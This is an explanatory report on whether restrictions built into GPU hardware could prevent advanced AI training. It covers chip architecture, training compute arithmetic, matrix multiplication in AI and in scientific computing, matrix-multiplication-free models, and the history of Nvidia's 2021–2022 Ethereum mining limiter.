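# Can hardware restrictions on GPUs prevent the training of advanced AI models?

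## What a GPU does when it trains a model, and the kinds of restriction

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers first made GPUs to draw images for computer games. Scientists now also run simulations on them, and AI companies use them to train models, often thousands at a time. Could a manufacturer sell a GPU that runs games and simulations well but cannot train an advanced AI model? If so, a government worried about such models could restrict their training without affecting gamers and scientists, and would have less need to monitor who buys which chip.

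This question is about advanced models because anyone with a decent gaming card can train a small one. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, focus on general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability. They count only a handful of developers of such systems, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more and typically training on over 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They think governing those developers is both easier and more desirable than governing the start-ups and university groups that use the same hardware.

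### The parts of a GPU

The H100 is an accelerator, meaning a chip that its maker sells mainly for AI work in data centres. *Large-Scale Distributed Training*, a Stanford lecture (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), describes its parts. The chip has 144 near-identical processors, of which Nvidia enables 132 to allow for manufacturing defects. Each processor has a vector unit made up of 128 ordinary arithmetic circuits, which apply one instruction to many separate numbers. Each clock tick, every circuit does a multiply-add, which is one multiplication followed by one addition. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, so a multiply-add counts as two FLOP and the vector unit does 256 FLOP per tick.

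Four matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, sit next to the vector unit. Each multiplies two small tables of numbers in a single operation. Together they do 4,096 FLOP per tick, sixteen times the vector unit's rate. Over the whole chip, the vector units reach 67 TFLOPS (trillion FLOP per second) and the matrix units 989. This comparison somewhat overstates the matrix units' advantage, because they take in 16-bit numbers and the vector units take in 32-bit ones. But AI computations can be done at low precision, so developers can still use the matrix units' higher speed.

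Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* says that matrix units are meant for both machine learning and scientific applications, and that work which does not break down into small matrix blocks runs on the vector units instead. Graphics chips have matrix units too. Nvidia's whitepaper on one such chip, the GA102, lists them beside the circuits that trace rays of light. O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought gaming cards in bulk and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

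A GPU's arithmetic circuits fetch the numbers they work on from memory. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, which can deliver up to 3,352 GB per second. This rate, called the memory bandwidth, limits the speed of many programs, however fast the arithmetic circuits are. Nvidia illustrates this with its older V100 chip, which can do 125 TFLOPS and read about 900 GB per second. A program must therefore do about 139 operations for every byte it reads from main memory, or the chip's matrix units will sit idle part of the time. A neural network layer that processes 512 inputs together does 315 operations per byte, so its speed is limited by arithmetic. With a single input, the same layer does only one operation per byte and spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

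Interconnect is the set of links that chips use to exchange data while they work on one job. These links get slower with distance. Fei-Fei and colleagues report that in the cluster Meta built to train Llama 3, the links carry 900 GB per second between the eight GPUs of one server, 50 GB per second between GPUs in a group of 3,072, and less than that across all 24,576 GPUs.

Two layers of software sit between a user's program and these circuits. The driver runs on the host computer and turns the program's requests into commands for the GPU. The firmware is the manufacturer's code on the card, and it manages things like start-up and clock speed. An owner can swap one version of a driver for another far more easily than alter a circuit, and firmware falls somewhere in between, so how hard a restriction is to remove depends on where it sits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari,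 2026), a review of twenty proposed mechanisms, notes that the H100 checks its firmware for a valid signature when it starts, using keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. The H100 also has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and traffic over the links, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them.

### Training, inference and the size of the job

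An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the parameters using data. In the simplest way of sharing this work among many GPUs, each GPU holds a copy of the model and takes its own batch of examples. It runs the examples forward through the model and measures the error, then works backward to find how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The GPUs average these results over the interconnect, every copy updates its parameters by the same amount, and the process repeats with new examples. Inference, the use of the finished model, needs only the forward run.

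A rule of thumb gives the arithmetic that training requires:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online guide How To Scale Your Model, derives a figure of six FLOP per parameter per token for training. In the forward run, each parameter takes part in one multiply-add per token, which is two FLOP. (Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the same figure for many common types of layer.) The backward run adds four FLOP because it needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find the correction to the parameters and another to pass the error back to the previous layer. Inference uses only the forward run, so it takes two FLOP per parameter per token.

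The rule leaves out the work of comparing every token with every other token. That work exceeds the rest when texts are very long, past roughly 64,000 tokens in a model with an internal width of about 8,000. Some models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and for those models only that fraction counts.

By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Resource Accounting*, a university lecture (Ahn, 2026), includes this case as an exercise, with 1,024 H100s running at half their peak speed. They would need about 144 days, while a single H100 would need around 400 years.

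A single H100 could not hold the model during training. Fei-Fei and colleagues count four numbers stored for every parameter (the parameter, its correction and two running averages), at two bytes each. For 70 billion parameters that is 560 GB, which would fill the memory of seven H100s and leave no room for intermediate results. Developers therefore have to split the model as well as the data across GPUs, which must constantly exchange results. A training run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is no longer remarkable. It is below the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs have grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade.

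Training and inference also depend on different parts of the chip. Training processes data in large batches, so arithmetic speed tends to limit it. Memory speed limits a chatbot that produces one token at a time for a few users. Slowing only the matrix units would therefore hurt training more than this kind of inference, and slowing only the memory would hurt training less.

### Five kinds of restriction

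Proposals to restrict GPUs differ a good deal in what they act on.

- A workload limiter acts on the program. It slows the chip only when it recognises a particular kind of calculation, as Nvidia's limiter of 2021 did with cryptocurrency mining.
- A fixed cap acts on the chip, usually on its speed. The maker sets it at manufacture and it applies to every program, game and training run alike.
- An interconnect limit acts on the group of chips. Each chip keeps its full speed, but it can exchange data quickly with only a few others, or only slowly with any.
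- A licence lock acts on permission to run. The chip works only while it holds a valid, cryptographically signed licence, and stops or slows when the licence expires.
- Access control acts on the customer. Export rules decide who may buy an accelerator, and a cloud company can refuse to rent one.

These restrictions are at very different stages of development. Ansari rates export controls and refusal by cloud companies as deployable today (both are already in use), off-switches that depend on a licence as still requiring research and development, and interconnect limits inside the chip as speculative.

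Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a fixed cap leaves the chip unable to run frontier models even when everyone wants it to. They propose circuits that restrict the chip's internal memory system on command and lift the restriction afterwards. They leave open what gives the command. It could be a detector on the chip or a signed message from an outside authority, so the same circuits could serve a workload limiter or a licence lock.

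### The sceptical argument

Many people who know the hardware would say it is impossible to build a GPU that is good for everything except AI training.

1. Training an AI model is almost entirely matrix multiplication.
2. Other valuable computing needs the same operation.
3. Nothing inside a chip can reliably detect which purpose the operation serves.
4. So any restriction on the chip either harms other users or leaves them, and AI developers with them, a way round it.

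Therefore control must fall on access: on who gets the chips.

The opening premise has good support if it refers to the amount of arithmetic. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* calls matrix multiplication a fundamental building block of neural networks, and the factor of six above counts only matrix multiplications. Doubling the sides of two square matrices requires eight times the arithmetic but moves only four times the data, so large matrix multiplications keep a chip's arithmetic circuits busy in a way that few operations do. *How To Scale Your Model* gives this as a large part of the reason why researchers chose architectures built on matrix multiplication. The small steps between the multiplications do little arithmetic per byte of data, so they take up a larger share of the training time than of the FLOP count.

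The second premise is true, but "needs" is a matter of degree. A cap that took 2% off the speed of games and 90% off the speed of training would harm other users slightly, and a government might well accept that. Finding out how close a real chip could come to this would take measurements. Ma and Forzani lean towards the sceptics. They decided against throttling the arithmetic circuits partly because doing so has a bigger impact on other workloads. However, their simulations ran inference routines on a model of an older accelerator, so they provide little evidence about training.

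Cloud companies can already classify their customers' jobs fairly well from power use and network traffic, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested whether this works when customers disguise their work.

Even if all three premises are true, the fourth claim doesn't fully follow from them. The argument is strong against workload limiters, which have to recognise the program, but weaker against interconnect limits. A game runs on one card and an advanced training run on thousands, so a limit on the connections between cards can separate the two without identifying what the arithmetic is for, though it would also slow scientific simulations spread over many chips. A licence lock doesn't need to identify the computation either, because a person or an authority outside the chip makes the decision. One could fairly call a licence lock a form of access control that continues after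 the sale, in which case the sceptics' conclusion still holds but covers more than export rules.

### What "prevent" could mean

Much disagreement about these restrictions comes from the word "prevent", which can mean making training impossible, making it much more expensive, or delaying it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes mechanisms in hardware and firmware that would prevent training in the strict sense, by making training above a set amount of compute "physically or cryptographically infeasible". It acknowledges that its most ambitious design still needs considerable research and development. Slowing chips down cannot make training impossible, because any chip that can multiply and add can contribute to training a model, given enough time and enough other chips. Only a mechanism that stops the chip completely, or keeps the developer from obtaining it,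 could do that.

Slower chips do make training more expensive. Removing an H100's matrix units would be a far harsher restriction than halving their speed. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on the remaining vector units would take about 15 times as long, or nearly six years on 1,024 chips, assuming the chips still reach half their peak speed. The developer could instead buy about 15,000 chips and finish in the original 144 days, if the larger group loses nothing to communication. A university could not afford that many chips, but Meta's cluster for Llama 3 was larger.

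Delay is the most modest aim, but it may be enough for some purposes. Ma and Forzani argue that throttling a model so that it takes longer to produce the same output "buys time for investigation". They are discussing a model that is already running, but the argument also applies to training. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a fifteenfold handicap is equivalent to about two years of growth.

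## Matrix multiplication in AI and in other computing

The sceptical argument starts from the claims that AI training is almost entirely matrix multiplication and that other valuable computing needs it too. Both claims are broadly true, but most other programs use matrix multiplication far less than AI does.

### The operation and its cost

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, take a row from the first and a column from the second, multiply their entries in pairs, and add up the products. That sum is one entry of the result, in the place where the row and the column meet. For example:

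```
| 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     | 19  22 |
| 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =  | 43  50 |
```

The first row and first column give 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The first row and second column give 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. The second row gives 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43 and 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

This took eight multiplications and four additions. For two square matrices with N rows each, *High Performance Matrix Multiplication* (2025) gives the exact count as 2N³ − N², since each of the N² entries needs N multiplications and N − 1 additions. Engineers usually ignore the missing addition and treat every step as a full multiply-add, a convention that *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026) sets out. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix then costs

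FLOP ≈ 2 × m × n × k

For the small example this gives 16 instead of 12. When k is in the thousands, as it is in AI, the error is negligible.

A neural network layer turns a list of numbers that represents a token into another list. Each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers, and the weights are the model's parameters. If each token's inputs form a row of a matrix X, and the weights for each output form a column of a matrix W, the product XW contains every output for every token. In an example from *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026), a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs needs about 16 million multiplications per token, and a model with 2 billion parameters has dozens of such layers.

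The forward run computes XW, and the backward run computes two more products of the same size. Both use dY, a table of how much the error would change if each output changed slightly. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) calls these products dX, which goes back to the previous layer, and dW, which is used to correct the weights.

- Y = X W
- dX = dY Wᵀ
- dW = Xᵀ dY

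The small T means the table's rows and columns are swapped. If there are M tokens, K inputs and N outputs, the three products together take 6 × M × K × N FLOP. The layer has K × N parameters, so this matches the rule of six.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which also include a step called attention, where the model compares tokens with one another. Attention consists of two more matrix products with a softmax between them (*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, 2026). Softmax uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. The rule of six omits these two matrix products, but they made up only about 2% of the FLOP in the main training configuration of *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

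### How much of training is matrix multiplication

Ivanov and colleagues measured the share for one layer of BERT-large, an early transformer, while training it on Nvidia's old V100 accelerator.

| Kind of step | Share of FLOP | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalisation, including softmax | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Operations on one number at a time | 0.03% | 13.5% |

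So the first premise is true of arithmetic but exaggerated for time. The other steps spend most of their time waiting for memory, and the software caused some of this waiting. When the researchers merged neighbouring steps, so that numbers moved to and from memory less often, and stored the tables in a better order, the layer trained 1.30 times as fast as with general-purpose software.

More recent figures look similar. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) reports that matrix products took about 60% of the forward and backward time when Llama 3 8B was trained on eight of AMD's MI300X accelerators. That figure excludes attention, whose arithmetic is mostly matrix products, so the full share was higher. The training also did not use tools that merge steps automatically, which could have raised the share further. For inference with a 32-billion-parameter model, *PipeWeave* (Zhang, Cui and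 colleagues, 2026) gives 73% of the time while the model reads a prompt and 65% while it writes an answer, again counting attention separately.

Chip makers have also been speeding up matrix units faster than the circuits around them. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) gives the timing of one small block of attention on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The two matrix products take 2,048 clock cycles, and so do the exponentials, even though the products come to nearly 17 million FLOP by the formula above and there are only about 33,000 exponentials. Good software runs both at once, and in one profile the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of 2,125 cycles. The balance between the two kinds of work can change with each chip generation, and Nvidia has since doubled the speed of the exponential circuits in Blackwell Ultra, according to *Fast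 Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026). The balance also changes with the design of the models. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) compares older and newer designs and concludes that matrix multiplication still dominates, but that its share is "no longer overwhelming", because newer models do more preparation and routing around it.

The gap between the two shares matters to anyone who wants to restrict training by slowing matrix multiplication. Suppose the products take a share p of the running time and a restriction makes them s times slower. If nothing else changes,

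new running time = (1 − p) + p × s

times the old one. With p at 61%, products at half speed make training take 1.6 times as long, and products at a tenth of the speed make it take 6.5 times as long. Part of any restriction is therefore lost on time that the chip was spending on other things.

Even these figures may be too high, because a chip often waits for data during matrix products too. The training run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* used 21% of the peak arithmetic speed of its B300 accelerators. A somewhat lower peak would have slowed that run, but probably less than proportionally. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (Domke, Vatai and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect when arithmetic gets faster. Switching from 32-bit arithmetic to the V100's matrix units made a plain matrix product 7.6 times as fast, but BERT only 3.4 times as fast.

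### From one large product to many multiply-adds

A GPU cannot compute a large matrix product all at once, so its software divides the result into tiles. Ma and Forzani used tiles of 128 × 128 entries in their simulations and found them close to optimal on various hardware configurations. A 4,096 × 4,096 result contains 1,024 such tiles. If each of the H100's 132 processors works on one tile at a time, the chip needs eight rounds, and some processors are idle in the last one. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) calls these rounds waves and estimates the time for the whole product by adding up their times.

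The processor computes a tile in steps, working along the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second one piece at a time. If each piece is 32 numbers long, the processor loads a block of 128 × 32 numbers from the first matrix and a block of 32 × 128 from the second, multiplies the two blocks, and adds the result to 128 × 128 running totals. It then loads the next pair of blocks. Each step loads 8,192 numbers and does 524,288 multiply-adds, so the processor uses each number 128 times before discarding it.

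The processor passes the blocks to its matrix units in still smaller pieces. Domke and colleagues list the V100's matrix unit as 4 × 4 × 4, meaning it multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiply-adds. It multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps the totals at 32 bits to limit the buildup of rounding errors. Google's early AI chips had much larger units, of 128 × 128.

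This procedure doesn't require a matrix unit. The vector unit can do the same 524,288 multiply-adds, 128 at a time. This takes 4,096 clock ticks, compared with 256 for the H100's matrix units. The results may differ in the last digits because the circuits round differently or add in a different order, but training tolerates much larger errors. A GPU isn't necessary either. Domke and colleagues ran a set of 64-bit matrix products on an ordinary Intel processor. The calculation took 12.5 seconds with the processor's vector instructions and 34.2 seconds without them.

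To remove matrix multiplication entirely, a chip maker would have to remove multiplication and addition, which every game and simulation also needs.

### Who else multiplies matrices

Graphics programs constantly multiply matrices, but the matrices are tiny. To move, turn or resize an object, a game writes each of the object's points as four numbers and multiplies them by a 4 × 4 matrix, which takes 16 multiply-adds. A game that did this to ten million points sixty times a second would need about 0.02 TFLOPS, and the H100's vector units alone provide 67 TFLOPS. Slowing the matrix units would not noticeably affect this work.

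Games use the matrix units on gaming cards for AI inference. With Nvidia's DLSS, the GPU draws each frame at a lower resolution and a neural network enlarges it, which raises the frame rate. A restriction on the matrix units would slow this process. Players could go back to drawing every frame at full resolution, but the frame rate would be lower and many would be annoyed.

Signal processing relies on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The simplest way to compute it is to multiply the signal by a large matrix. For a signal with 1,024 samples, the matrix is 1,024 × 1,024 and the multiplication takes about a million multiply-adds. The fast Fourier transform uses repeated patterns in that matrix to get the same answer in about ten thousand steps. Programmers have used the fast version for decades, so most signal processing never performs the full matrix multiplication.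 But Domke and colleagues cite work that runs two-dimensional Fourier transforms on matrix units, so some users in this field have an interest in those units.

The second premise ought to be strongest in science, where Domke and colleagues tested it. They studied 77 programs that supercomputing centres and vendors use to compare machines, from fields such as physics, chemistry, climate and engineering. They measured how long each program spent in library routines for dense matrices, meaning matrices in which most entries are not zero. For programs that use no outside libraries, they inspected 598 pieces of code by hand. Only ten of the 77 programs multiplied dense matrices or passed related work to a library. A supercomputer that divided its time equally among all 77 would spend 3.5% of that time on matrix products.

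Many programs that contain a matrix routine spend little of their time in it. On Japan's K computer, programs that probably used such routines accounted for 53.4% of the machine time for which Domke and colleagues had data. Yet they estimated that a hardware unit that made matrix operations four times as fast would have saved only 5.3% of the K computer's time, and that an infinitely fast unit would have saved 7.1%.

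The formula from the training example shows what these shares would mean if matrix products became ten times slower.

| Program | Share of time in matrix products | Running time if products were ten times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack, the test that ranks supercomputers | 76.8% | 7.9 times as long |
| BERT-large layer, training (Ivanov and colleagues) | 61.0% | 6.5 times as long |
| Laghos, a physics program | 41.2% | 4.7 times as long |
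| NTChem, a chemistry program | 25.8% | 3.3 times as long |
| Average of the 77 programs | 3.5% | 1.3 times as long |

The comparison is rough, since the scientific shares come from ordinary processors and the BERT share comes from a GPU that was already using its matrix units. Even so, most scientific programs would clearly be affected very little, while a few would be affected about as much as AI.

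Since Domke and colleagues published in 2020, scientists have had time to adapt their programs to the matrix units that AI companies pay for, but they still disagree about how well this works. One example is the stencil, a calculation common in physical simulation that updates every point of a grid from its neighbours. Memory speed usually limits stencils, so faster arithmetic shouldn't help. *Can Tensor Cores Benefit Memory-Bound Kernels?* (2025) calculates that matrix units can speed up such work by at most 1.33 times at 64-bit precision, and reports that they usually slowed it down in tests. *Do We Need Tensor Cores for Stencil Computations?* (2026) cites several recent studies that ran stencils on matrix units with substantial speedups, and sets out to explain the contradiction. If the 1.33 limit is right, a simulation that lost its matrix units would lose at most a quarter of its speed,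 but it could lose more if the newer studies are right.

### High-precision science on low-precision circuits

Numerical precision might seem a better way to separate AI developers from scientists, because AI developers can use 16-bit or smaller numbers, while many scientists need 64-bit ones. A GPU maker could then slow only the low-precision matrix units without affecting those scientists' work.

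The difficulty is that scientists have learned to get high-precision results out of low-precision units. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme, and it resembles long multiplication. Suppose a calculator can only multiply two-digit numbers and somebody needs 1234 × 5678. They can split the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78, and do four small multiplications:

- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts ten thousand times
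- 12 × 78 = 936 and 34 × 56 = 1,904, which count a hundred times
- 34 × 78 = 2,652, which counts once

Adding 6,720,000, 284,000 and 2,652 gives 7,006,652, the exact answer. The Ozaki scheme applies the same method to whole matrices. As *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) explains, it replaces one high-precision matrix product with a sum of several low-precision ones, each small enough for the matrix unit to compute without rounding error.

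The more products the scheme needs, the slower it runs. If it splits each matrix into four slices, the most accurate result takes sixteen products. Matching ordinary 64-bit accuracy takes fewer, though the number depends on how widely the entries vary in size. When Domke and colleagues tried the scheme on a V100, it reached between 0.6 and 1.1 TFLOPS, while the chip's own 64-bit circuits reached 7.2. But they also cite a test on Nvidia's Titan RTX, a card with few 64-bit circuits, where the emulation was faster.

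The scheme has improved much since then. The survey *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes versions that run on 8-bit integer units and on 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point units. It also describes a second form of the scheme, which splits the numbers by their remainders after division. For large matrices, according to the survey, the speed of the 8-bit integer units determines how fast the emulated multiplication runs. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) aims to speed up the 8-bit floating-point version, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the scheme to 4-bit units. Nvidia has offered this kind of emulation in cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix routines, since 2025.

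Emulation moves programs dominated by dense matrix products onto the circuits that AI uses, so a cap on low-precision matrix units would slow chemists who use emulation as well as AI developers. But Domke and colleagues found few such programs, and emulation doesn't create many more.

Large, dense, low-precision matrix products are thus mostly an AI workload, though none of the three properties is unique to AI. Linpack's products are large and dense, and emulation can make them low-precision too. Scientists also train neural networks. When Domke and colleagues imagined a future supercomputer that spent a fifth of its time on AI, the saving from a fourfold faster matrix unit rose to 23.8%. So the second premise is right that a restriction on these products would hurt people outside AI, but the harm to most scientific programs and ordinary graphics would be slight.

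### Language models that avoid matrix multiplication

AI developers might be able to escape the restriction by building models that don't multiply matrices. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* that matrix multiplication is dominant mainly because GPUs are optimised for it. If they are right, chips that were bad at it might lead researchers to other designs.

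Zhu and colleagues built such a design, in which each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1. A weighted sum then needs no multiplication. With inputs 5, 2 and 7 and weights 1, 0 and −1, the answer is 5 − 7. An earlier family of models, BitNet, already did this in its layers but kept ordinary attention, which multiplies two matrices that the model computes afresh for each text. When Zhu and colleagues restricted those matrices to the same three values, training failed, so they replaced attention with a mechanism that carries a running summary from one token to the next and updates it one number at a time.

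They trained models of three sizes and compared each with a transformer of the same size on six language tests. The largest model had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Average score, MatMul-free | Average score, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 370 million | 40.3 | 41.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 46.2 | 48.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 49.9 | 50.7 |

These results are respectable. As the models grow, the gap in these averages widens from 0.8 points to 1.8 and then returns to 0.8, although Zhu and colleagues say that it narrows. Their other evidence for narrowing is a projection of training error, in which the new design overtakes the transformer at about 10^23 FLOP. That is some sixty times the compute of their largest run, which used about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP by the rule of six. They also report speed and memory figures for a model with 13 billion parameters, but they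 gave that model random weights instead of training it.

A more basic problem for anyone trying to get round a training restriction is that "MatMul-free" describes only the model's forward pass. In the training procedure that Zhu and colleagues print, the backward pass still computes both of its matrix products. The chip could perhaps do the first by addition and subtraction, because one of the two matrices holds the weights, which are limited to three values. The second, which gives the corrections to the weights, multiplies the error signal by the layer's inputs, and neither of those is limited to three values. Methods of this kind also usually keep a full-precision copy of the weights throughout training to accumulate the corrections, as *Tequila* (2025) explains. Developers discard that copy when training ends. Zhu and colleagues trained their own models on eight H100s, and the largest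 took 173 hours.

Zhu and colleagues cite one method, by Kosson and colleagues, that removes multiplication from training as well, replacing it with approximations made of straight-line pieces. Using it at scale would require chips that compute those approximations quickly, but GPU makers have focused on speeding up multiplication.

Most later work has focused on running such models efficiently. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) adapted the smallest of the three models to an experimental Intel chip. *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model* (2025) proposed a variant of the design. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* runs a BitNet model with 2 billion parameters on ordinary processors. That model's developers trained it on 4 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP by the rule of six. This is half a percent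 of the European Union's 10^25 threshold.

These methods could weaken a restriction on inference, since a model with three-valued weights runs tolerably on chips without matrix units. They help much less with training a model in the first place. *FairyFuse* (2026), which also runs language models on ordinary processors without multiplication, starts from models already trained at 16-bit precision and converts them with only a short further round of training.

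## Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter, 2021–2022

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a gaming card that slowed down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum but otherwise ran normally. No other product has come as close to a workload limiter for AI training. Miners eventually defeated it. The case is mixed evidence on whether such limiters work, though people often cite it as proof that they don't.

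### Why miners bought gaming cards

Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared record of transactions. Until September 2022, it relied on miners to add to that record. A miner's computer combined a batch of new transactions, called a block, with a guessed number and ran the combination through a fixed calculation called a hash, whose result looks random. If the result was small enough, the miner could add the block and received new coins, called ether. If not, the computer guessed again. Someone in the network succeeded about every 13 seconds (Wilson, 2022, *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*). Most miners joined pools that divided rewards by hash rate, the number of guesses a machine makes per second. A good graphics card had a hash rate of tens of millions of guesses per second, or tens of megahashes per second (MH/s).

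Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, estimated that one RTX 3090, then Nvidia's top gaming card, could earn about $15 a day from mining. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, and left few for shops. Because miners could later sell the cards to gamers, a gaming card was a safer investment than a machine that could only mine. Nvidia disliked these resales because a flood of used cards had hurt its sales when an earlier mining boom ended in 2018.

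### How Ethash works

Ethereum's hash was called Ethash. Its designers wanted anyone with an ordinary computer to be able to mine, so they looked for a calculation in which a specialised chip would have little advantage over a GPU. They chose one that depends on memory. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash* specifies these steps:

1. The computer generates a large table of random-looking data. The table started at about 1 GB and grew by about 8 MB every 30,000 blocks, so by early 2021 it took up 4.4 GB.
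2. For each guess, the card hashes a summary of the block together with the guessed number to get a starting value.
3. It uses that value to pick a place in the table, reads 128 bytes there, and mixes them into the value.
4. It does this 64 times. Each place depends on what the card read before, so the card can't work out the whole list in advance.
5. It hashes the final value and checks whether the result is small enough.

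One guess therefore requires reading 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. The table is far too big for the small, fast memory inside the chip, so nearly all of these reads go to the card's main memory, whose bandwidth limits how fast the card can guess. An RTX 3090 making 121 million guesses per second reads about 990 GB per second, roughly as much as its memory can deliver.

Mining does far less arithmetic per byte of data than training does. Its mixing step takes one multiplication and one simple bit operation for every four bytes, or half an operation per byte, while a neural network layer working on a large batch performs 315.

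### What Nvidia disclosed about detection

Wuebbling (2021) wrote for Nvidia in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver detects "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cuts the hash rate by around 50%. He didn't say which attributes it detects or how it slows the card.

Others had to guess how the limiter detected mining. On the day of the announcement, Smith and Cutress supposed that the driver examined the mathematics running on the chip, but they couldn't tell whether it then lowered the clock speed or withheld part of the hardware. Three months later, Smith (2021) suggested in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* that the driver looked at memory access instead. He argued that Ethash is easy to distinguish from games and even from other kinds of computing because it is limited by memory bandwidth and consists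 almost entirely of random reads. This is plausible, but Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. The driver also checked the width of the card's connection to the rest of the computer, presumably because miners often attach many cards to one machine over narrow connections that few gamers would use.

The limiter seems to have caused few false alarms. Smith never saw it trigger in any other use of the RTX 3060, and Nvidia said that games and other computing ran as before. So a GPU maker can pick out one program without affecting other customers, at least when the program is as unusual as Ethash.

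Nvidia told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would stop users from removing the limiter (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). The card checked for Nvidia's cryptographic signature and rejected altered drivers.

### How long the limiter held

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. Within three weeks, Nvidia broke its own limiter by releasing a test driver for developers that lacked much of the limiting code. The signature checks did not block the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia could not undo the mistake because the driver had no expiry date and too many people already had copies (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux, and because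 the check on the card's connection still worked.

Nvidia restored the limit in a later driver, but owners of existing cards could decline to install it. In mid-May, Nvidia therefore began shipping RTX 3060s with new firmware that did not work with older drivers. On 18 May it announced the same treatment for the more powerful RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, under the label "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* states that this applied only to newly made cards. Nvidia never limited the RTX 3090, whose high price made it less attractive to miners.

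The new version of the limiter held mining to half speed for less than three months. By 15 August 2021, a mining program called NBMiner had raised the speed of limited cards from 50% to between 68% and 70% of normal, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). The speed stayed at that level for almost nine months. Some miners used the idle part of the card to mine a second coin at the same time, and others fell for malware posing as an unlocking tool. Meanwhile, Nvidia launched two new cards with a revised limiter, the RTX 3050 and a 12 GB version of the RTX 3080.

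In early May 2022 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced that it had restored full speed on nearly every limited card except the RTX 3050 and the 12GB RTX 3080. Independent tests supported this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that an RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 MH/s to about 110 in one test. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX 3080* reports that the website Benchmark.pl got 117 MH/s from the same model, up from 85–88. Soon afterwards NiceHash claimed to reach about 90% of full speed on the two remaining cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

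Nvidia itself removed the limiter in October 2022, about a month after Ethereum stopped using miners. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirms the removal with a test on Ethereum Classic, a smaller coin with nearly the same algorithm. With the new driver, an RTX 3080 Ti's mining speed rose from 75 to 103 MH/s.

### AMD's refusal

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in gaming cards, declined to introduce a similar limiter. In March 2021 Nish Neelalojanan, a product manager at the company, said that it would not block mining or any other kind of work, according to PC Gamer's *AMD refuses to limit cryptocurrency mining*.

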